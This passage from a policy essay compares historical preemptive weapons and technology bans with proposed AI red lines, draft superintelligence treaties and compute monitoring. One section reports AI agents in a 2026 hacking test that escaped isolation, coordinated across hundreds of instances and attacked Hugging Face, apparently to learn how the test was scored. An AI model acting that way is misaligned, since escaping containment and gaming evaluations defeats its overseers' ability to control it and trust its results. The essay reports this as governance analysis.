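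Watts warns that politics, timing and individual people can matter more than any of these traits. He also thinks states can resist banning a weapon but accept limits on its use, which is nearly the opposite of what Scharre and Lamberth conclude from submarines. Both theories deal only with weapons, so they explain little about cloning, genome editing, geoengineering or gene drives, where the main reason to resist a ban is the benefit to civilians.

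### The cases compared

The ratings in the table are rough judgements of the situation when states made the decision. "Capable states" are those that could have developed the technology fairly soon, and a "shock" is an event that had already alarmed governments or the public.

| Case | Military value | Substitute | Capable states | Prior shock | Civilian benefit | Forum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
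| Exploding bullets, 1868 | Modest | Ordinary bullets, shells | Several | None | None | Invited powers | Kept in part |
| Balloon bombing, 1899 | Unknown | Artillery, at short range | Several | None | Air travel, exempt | Invited powers | Expired, renewal failed |
| Weapons in Antarctica, 1959 | Low | Bases elsewhere | Few | Clashes, 1952–53 | Research, exempt | Twelve states, unanimous | Kept |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Low, later higher | Missiles | Two | Starfish Prime, 1962 | None | Superpower deal, then UN | No proven breach, under strain |
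| Nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971 | Low | Submarines | Two | None | None | Superpower draft, majority vote | No proven breach |
| Environmental warfare, 1977 | Low | Bombing | Few | Rainmaking exposed | Rainmaking, exempt | Superpower draft, majority vote | No proven breach |
| Antarctic mining, 1991 | None | Mines elsewhere | Several | Oil spills, 1989 | Possible, distant | Unanimous | Kept |
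| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Modest | Dazzlers, bullets | Few, expected to grow | None | Other lasers, exempt | Consensus | No confirmed use in war |
| Heritable genome editing, 1997 | None | Embryo testing | None yet | None | Possible, distant | Regional, optional | Kept, apart from one disputed technique |
| Human cloning, 2005 | None | Fertility treatment | Several | Dolly, 1997 | Hoped for from research | Majority vote | Declaration, no treaty |
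| Geoengineering, 2010 | None | Cutting emissions | Many | Planned iron releases | Possibly large | Consensus, non-binding | Reaffirmed, some small releases |
| Gene drives, 2018 | None | Bed nets, drugs | Few | None | Possibly large | Consensus, non-binding | No known release |
| Autonomous weapons, from 2013 | High | Remote control, unless jammed | Many | Reports from wars | Shared software | Consensus | No ban by late November 2026 |

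### What goes with agreement

Having a substitute is the factor most closely associated with states agreeing to ban a weapon. In six of the seven weapons agreements, governments had another way to do much the same job. A substitute matters more than low value alone, because states gave up exploding bullets and blinding lasers even though both were useful. Autonomous weapons have no equally good substitute, since remote control fails when an enemy jams the radio link.

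The ban on bombing from balloons is the exception. In 1899 governments did not know how valuable bombing from the air would be or who would be best at it, so a ban seemed to protect nearly everyone. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy expected to be ahead, and keeping the ban would have meant giving up an advantage. A valuable weapon can therefore lead states that expect to fall behind to support a ban, and states that expect to lead to oppose it.

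A prior shock is a poor predictor of whether states will agree to a ban. Shocks preceded seven of the thirteen cases, including human cloning and autonomous weapons, on which states have no treaty. Shocks do seem to affect timing, however. In January 1989 an Argentine ship spilled fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula, and in March the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled far more oil in Alaska. Within months Australia and France had abandoned the mining convention they had helped to negotiate.

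The form of the agreements varied with the civilian benefit governments expected. When many governments hoped for large benefits, as with geoengineering, gene drives and research cloning, states adopted only non-binding texts. ENMOD is binding, but it exempts peaceful use. The Oviedo Convention binds its parties and has no such exemption for heritable editing, but a government that disliked it could stay out.

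A forum's voting rules matter mainly when a capable state objects. Such a state can block a text that needs consensus, as Russia did over autonomous weapons, or refuse to join one adopted by majority vote, as Britain said it would over human cloning. The leading air powers also stayed out of the 1907 balloon ban.

It also helped when only a few states had to agree. The United States and the Soviet Union could settle the terms for orbit and the seabed largely between themselves, as Scharre and Lamberth would predict. But sixteen states agreed in 1868, so a small group is not essential.

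### What goes with lasting

How long a ban lasts depends more on what later happens to the technology than on why states agreed to the ban. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco argues that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. The ban on bombing from the air fits her argument, and the orbital ban has come under strain as satellites have become better targets.

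The clearest evidence comes from comparing the same weapon at different times. Armies used gas heavily in the First World War but hardly at all on European battlefields in the Second, and fear of retaliation was only part of the reason. Scharre and Lamberth think the 1925 protocol against gas helped but was not decisive. Generals in 1915 hoped gas would break the deadlock in the trenches, but by 1939 they knew it would not. The 1868 declaration supports the same conclusion, because armies kept some parts of its rule and dropped others.

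The balloon ban is weaker evidence than people usually assume that bans break under pressure. The 1899 declaration lasted only five years, which let each power decide again once it knew more. It had expired by 1914, and Germany and France had not accepted the renewal, so their air raids that year violated neither declaration. Nobody can say whether a permanent ban would have lasted longer or been violated.

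Rivals also affect how long restraint lasts. Henry VIII of England restricted gun ownership to the rich in 1523, but dropped the limit 20 years later when he went to war with France. In the early 1600s Japan's new rulers, the Tokugawa, put gunsmiths on salary and ordered very few guns, and the country largely gave up firearms for 250 years. Japan had no dangerous rival until American warships arrived in 1853, and it rearmed quickly after that.

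A ban can also influence later law even when it fails. The 1868 principle of unnecessary suffering supported the ban on expanding bullets and, a century later, the campaign against blinding lasers. Lawyers kept returning to the 1907 rule on undefended towns until states agreed on fuller protection in 1977. That protection was a real benefit, but it came 70 years after the original rule, too late for people in the cities bombed in the meantime.

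### Why so few cases cannot settle it

Thirteen cases are too few to separate six possible causes. Even if each cause could only be high or low, there would be 64 combinations (2⁶), and the table could cover at most 13 of them. It covers fewer because the causes occur together. For example, nuclear weapons in orbit and on the seabed both had low value, good substitutes and only two capable states, so nobody can tell which of these mattered.

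The cases are not independent, because negotiators copied from one treaty to the next and the same two superpowers shaped several of them. Scharre and Lamberth, like Watts, drew their factors from the historical record, so the factors' fit with much of that record does not test them. A real test would be to predict the outcome of an unfinished negotiation.

### Technologies nobody wanted

The selection of cases is a bigger problem. Suppose engineers propose 20 weapons, ten useful and ten useless, and that without a treaty states would build all the useful ones and no others. States then ban eight of the useless weapons and one useful one, and the ban on the useful one fails. Eight of the nine bans, about 89 percent, would appear to have succeeded, although none of them changed what any state did.

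Scharre and Lamberth define success as restraint in what states do, and they list ENMOD as a success, although armies probably had no environmental modification weapon worth using.

The other half of the problem is that few people count technologies that states abandoned without a treaty. Matthijs Maas, in his Verfassungsblog essay, lists many:

- The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust.
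- Edward Teller, an American physicist, proposed a bomb of ten gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Nobody built it.
- Nuclear-powered aircraft lost support because of their cost and the risk of accidents.

Such cases help advocates by showing that states can hold back from a promising technology more often than people think, but they help sceptics by making treaties look less necessary. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against radiological weapons in 1979. States never concluded it, but no army is known to have fielded the weapons since, which is about the same result as the seabed treaty produced.

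The motives are hard to establish in either kind of case. Maas warns that people can mistake caution for a judgement that the technology would never have worked. They can also give a treaty too much credit. Maas himself credits treaties with ending the Vietnam-era weather programmes, although the American rainmaking flights had stopped years before ENMOD.

Scharre and Lamberth describe the neutron bomb, which kills people while doing less damage to buildings, as a case of unspoken cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union. But by their own account, the United States halted its planned deployment in Europe after public protest. The halt shows restraint, but it is weak evidence of cooperation between rivals.

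### Weapons that planners did want

Planners did want some of the weapons that states gave up, which is the best reply to the selection objection. Engineers had tested the Orca seabed missile, the American armed services had asked for laser weapons, and Britain was manufacturing expanding bullets.

The lasers and the expanding bullets are better evidence than the other examples. In both cases a government gave up something it was making or had just ordered, partly because of international pressure. The US Navy had already turned Orca down, so it gave up little under the seabed treaty. Enthusiasm among engineers or officers does not show that a government would have paid for a weapon.

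The objection also assumes that a technology nobody wants will stay unwanted, but interest has since revived in seabed missiles and in weapons like the Soviet orbital bombardment system. A weapon's low value at signing may explain why states agreed to a ban, but it cannot explain why they hold back after the weapon becomes more valuable. If Russia does have a use for a nuclear weapon in orbit, each year it does not launch one is better evidence that the Outer Space Treaty restrains states than the decades when neither superpower had much reason to try.

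## What the precedents show about AI red lines

A ban is hardest to keep once the technology becomes valuable, and AI is already valuable while states have yet to agree on any ban. Advocates cite earlier agreements to show that states can still act in time. They give the agreement too much credit in two of their main examples, but several narrower red lines have close precedents.

### How advocates cite earlier agreements

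The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists five agreements as evidence that limits on AI are possible. It describes the 2005 declaration on human cloning as having "established a crucial global norm" against reproductive cloning, but that norm already existed, and the declaration only replaced a treaty that failed because some sponsors also wanted to ban research cloning. Supporters of AI red lines could learn from the mistake of trying to broaden the ban.

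The organisers also cite the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can cooperate despite distrust. The superpowers agreed on the text, but the Soviet Union was expanding its germ weapons programme when it signed. When a reader raised this online, the organisers replied that this was why they had asked for verification and enforcement, and that they wanted inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Their answer is reasonable, but in giving it they concede that the convention is a precedent for getting signatures, not compliance.

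A more ambitious proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that considers superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full draft treaty and lists precedents for its articles. For Article I, which prohibits developing superintelligence, it cites the blinding laser protocol as a precedent for preventing the development of a dangerous technology.

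That citation is wrong, because the protocol bans only use and transfer. Scher et al. partly acknowledge this, noting that the wording does not prohibit testing such a weapon. The biological and chemical weapons conventions would have been better precedents, since both prohibit development.

Scher and colleagues are more accurate about the 1975 Asilomar conference, which they rightly cite as evidence that scientists may accept limits on their own research. But the pause before the conference lasted only seven months, while the draft treaty might halt AI development for decades. They also say that a precedent shows a plan "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective", a distinction other advocates would do well to adopt.

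### How a halt would end

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how states would lift limits on AI development once they were no longer needed, and surveys the exit clauses of earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None of these clauses sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most cover states that want to leave early, and several let them do so by citing "extraordinary events". The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other parties still do not recognise its withdrawal.

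Finke then considers a cap on the computing power that developers may use to train an AI system, with China and the NATO countries as parties. He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties failed to agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. A party could also withdraw at four months' notice. Four months is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data centre, so the parties could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

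The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons also had a five-year term, and the leading air powers refused to extend it in 1907. A government that expected to lead in AI could likewise refuse to extend an AI ban. Finke himself warns that companies could spend the term preparing to race when it ended.

The biodiversity convention's decisions, which Finke's survey omits, do state the conditions for ending a restriction, but nobody is responsible for judging whether those conditions have been met. The 2015 summit on genome editing also left this job unassigned. An organisation like the one Finke proposes would do it, and this is the most useful part of his plan.

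### The closest precedent for each red line

A ban on using AI to attack people without human control is most like the laser protocol. Both forbid one use in war and leave the underlying technology legal. But states are less likely to accept this ban, because autonomy has no equally good substitute. Violations would also be harder to prove. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a report on a meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, notes that it is hard to tell whether a person has really reviewed a machine's decision or approved it automatically.

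A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is most like the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Each keeps a technology out of one dangerous place or role without restricting its other uses. Of the proposed red lines, the ban on AI launches probably has the best chance of becoming binding, because only nine states have nuclear weapons, human officers already control launches, and leaders have their own reasons to keep the decision to themselves. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though in a statement rather than a treaty.

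The rule would also share the weaknesses of the orbital ban. Other states could not see whether software or an officer had given an order, and installing software does not require a rocket launch that they could track. The rule might also fail to cover the greater danger, as Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty failed to cover the Soviet missile that stopped short of a full orbit. If an AI system warned a president of an incoming attack and recommended a response within four minutes, the president would still give the order and so comply with the rule, but would have little time to question the recommendation.

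Software that copies itself onto new computers without permission is more like a gene drive, because both could spread across borders and be hard to recall. Many African governments wanted gene drives, so states did not ban them. Few governments would publicly defend software that escapes its owner's control, so a ban should be easier to agree on. The wording would need care. One reader of the Global Call pointed out that evolutionary algorithms, which solve problems by copying and varying candidate solutions, also involve self-replication. Negotiators could avoid banning ordinary uses of these algorithms by limiting the rule to copying onto computers whose owners have not agreed.

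Building superintelligence is most like heritable genome editing. Scientists cannot fully test either one without doing it, people who never consented would bear the consequences, and prominent researchers have asked their colleagues to wait. If a rule depended on the developer's aim, as the Oviedo Convention's does, a company could escape it by saying that it was only building a better assistant. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by proposing limits on training and presuming that anyone who exceeds them without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

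Bans on human germline editing and on superintelligence differ most in how much harm a single violation could do. He Jiankui's experiment endangered three children, but the bans in other countries survived it. Scher and his co-authors think that one superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so the ban they propose would have to prevent every violation.

Some red lines may not need a new treaty. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons already forbid states from helping anyone acquire these weapons. According to The Future Society, several experts in London wanted courts to apply such treaties to AI because they feared that a new text would be weaker. But the conventions bind governments, so each government would still have to control its own companies.

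### How AI differs from the earlier technologies

AI has far more commercial value than anything states have banned preemptively. The rifle-mounted laser programme that the Pentagon cancelled in 1995 was worth about $250 million, much less than a large AI data centre costs. The experts in London expected companies to lobby against strict rules and threaten to withdraw their services. But commercial value is mostly an argument against broad bans, since a company would lose little from a rule against AI launching nuclear weapons.

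Private companies also build the leading systems. Earlier restrictions worked best when a government controlled the money or the licence, and worst with independent actors such as the company that spread iron in the Pacific. AI falls somewhere in between, because only a few companies can train the largest models and governments could license them. Several companies have set their own limits, which the organisers of the Global Call cite as evidence that red lines are practical. But companies can change these limits. In February 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

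General-purpose systems are hard to define by their design, because the same AI model can find a software flaw for an engineer who wants to fix it or a thief who wants to exploit it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the quantity of a chemical can show whether its supposed purpose is genuine. That check would not work for AI, because one copy of a model can serve any number of purposes.

AI is also developing faster than states usually negotiate. The campaign for the laser protocol took nine years, and the protocol took almost three more to enter into force. Finke considers the ozone agreements a useful model because states first agreed to study the problem and added binding limits two years later. But he argues that AI moves too fast for that order, so he would impose limits first and settle the conditions for lifting them later.

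### Monitoring data centres

Training the most advanced AI takes thousands of specialised chips, which makes it easier to monitor than germ weapons or genome editing. Scher and colleagues propose prohibiting training that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitoring training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. Governments would also have to put any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips into a monitored facility.

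Scher and his co-authors think that a data centre with more than 100,000 such chips is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. Finding groups of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult, so they would also track new chips from the factory. This is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors.

Satellites could find the largest data centres, as they found missile silos, but they would not show what the chips were calculating. Checking that would require monitoring equipment or inspectors inside, and some data centres also serve armies and intelligence agencies. The draft treaty allows less physical access at sensitive sites, which might make it acceptable to governments, but those sites are also where a government would be most likely to cheat.

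The limits would also become outdated quickly. Sixteen of the chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ calculations and 7.3 days to perform 10²². Scher and his co-authors estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, the same ability would need about a hundredth as much computing power after 4.2 years (3^4.2 ≈ 100). An unmonitored set of chips that cost about $500,000 in 2025 could then do in about a week what the treaty now prohibits.

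Nuclear inspectors can use a fixed threshold because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, which the IAEA puts at roughly eight kilograms, does not change. The computing power needed to train an AI model of a given capability falls by two-thirds every year, so the draft treaty also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips. None of the preemptive weapons bans restricted research, so this part of the plan has the least support in the precedents.

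Enforcing the research ban would require monitoring people as well as buildings. Scher and his co-authors estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Monitoring a group that size is feasible, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and many more have some technical knowledge.

### Red lines that are no longer hypothetical

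Events in 2026 have made some of the campaign's examples much less hypothetical. In July OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

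The break-in does not clearly cross the red line against releasing hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, since Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure and OpenAI did not release the agents deliberately. It is more relevant to the red line against systems that nobody can shut down immediately after losing control of them. OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were the likely attackers until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and a company cannot quickly shut down agents if it doesn't know they have escaped.

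The organisers of the Global Call had also quoted an OpenAI policy to halt further development of models with a critical level of hacking ability until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in its post *Path to Astra* that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached that level. It began releasing the model two days later, and reserved the full hacking abilities for a small group. OpenAI had paused some work in August to strengthen its controls, so it can argue that it followed its policy. But OpenAI judged its own compliance, and a ban on building such models would now come too late to be preemptive.

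Self-improvement is a similar case. The Future Society reports that participants in London thought any limit would seem arbitrary, because developers were already using AI to improve AI. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, using its own models, that Claude models led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. It is too late for a preemptive ban on any use of AI in AI research, but people still supervised the work at Anthropic, so a ban on AI improving itself without human authorisation could still be preemptive.

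### The White House accord and the talks with China

Governments responded to the events of 2026 with voluntary measures and talks. On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee on each company's board. These are procedures rather than prohibitions, and nobody can enforce them in court.

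Four days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the two names probably refer to the same subject. But a treaty against superintelligence in the stricter sense would need a definition that both governments accepted.

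According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. Trump and Xi were to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen the following week. However, Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

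The 1963 hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union is an encouraging precedent for starting with a modest channel for emergencies. The two countries agreed to set it up in June, after the Cuban missile crisis, and within four months they had also agreed to the test ban and the UN resolution on nuclear weapons in orbit. The hotline probably did not cause the later agreements, because the same fear of nuclear war motivated all three. But it shows that such a channel need not replace stronger measures.

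The Global Call urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, but its detailed plan proposed only a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing governments launching them. The accord and the dialogue neither invite nor launch negotiations.

### Does any earlier ban resemble one on advanced AI?

Sceptics argue that earlier bans are weak evidence of whether states would give up advanced AI, because those bans covered things that states did not much want, could not yet build or could easily replace. Superintelligence, if it worked as its developers hope, would be extremely valuable and have no substitute. The historical record mostly supports the sceptics. No binding, worldwide preemptive ban has held against a technology that many states could develop and expected to benefit from greatly. Geoengineering is probably the closest case, and states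 restricted it only in a non-binding decision.

Some advocates reply that a precedent can be useful without being very similar. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz accepts that AI has wider uses than nuclear weapons, is harder to detect and depends more on private developers, but finds that researchers also learn from nuclear policies that failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

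Finke cites an estimate that American AI models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. China might reject a cap that preserved this lead, and the United States might reject one that erased it. Hatz's review shows only that the analogy with earlier bans is worth studying, not that states would accept a ban.

The better reply to the sceptics, who assume superintelligence would benefit whoever built it, is that a government that expected to lose control of it would have little reason to want it, even if rivals were ahead. This too has a precedent. In 1962 the American nuclear test Starfish Prime damaged American satellites, and the next year both superpowers supported keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit.

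But this reply works only if governments believe the danger is real, and in 1963 they had already seen the damage. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to persuade leaders, but concede that in 2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop. The organisers of the Global Call left out the word "extinction" because they thought most heads of state and organisations would otherwise refuse to sign.

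Fear of disaster would not remove the incentive to cheat. A government might accept a 10 percent risk of disaster for a 90 percent chance of dominance, especially if it suspected that a rival was secretly taking the same gamble. Monitoring would have to improve as the potential gain from cheating grew.

Most participants at the London meeting wanted governments to write red lines into purchasing rules, industry-specific regulations and model laws that other countries could copy, without waiting for an ambitious treaty. That approach is more realistic than a worldwide halt, and it suits narrow prohibitions with close precedents. But it would not stop a company from building superintelligence in a country that had not adopted the rules.
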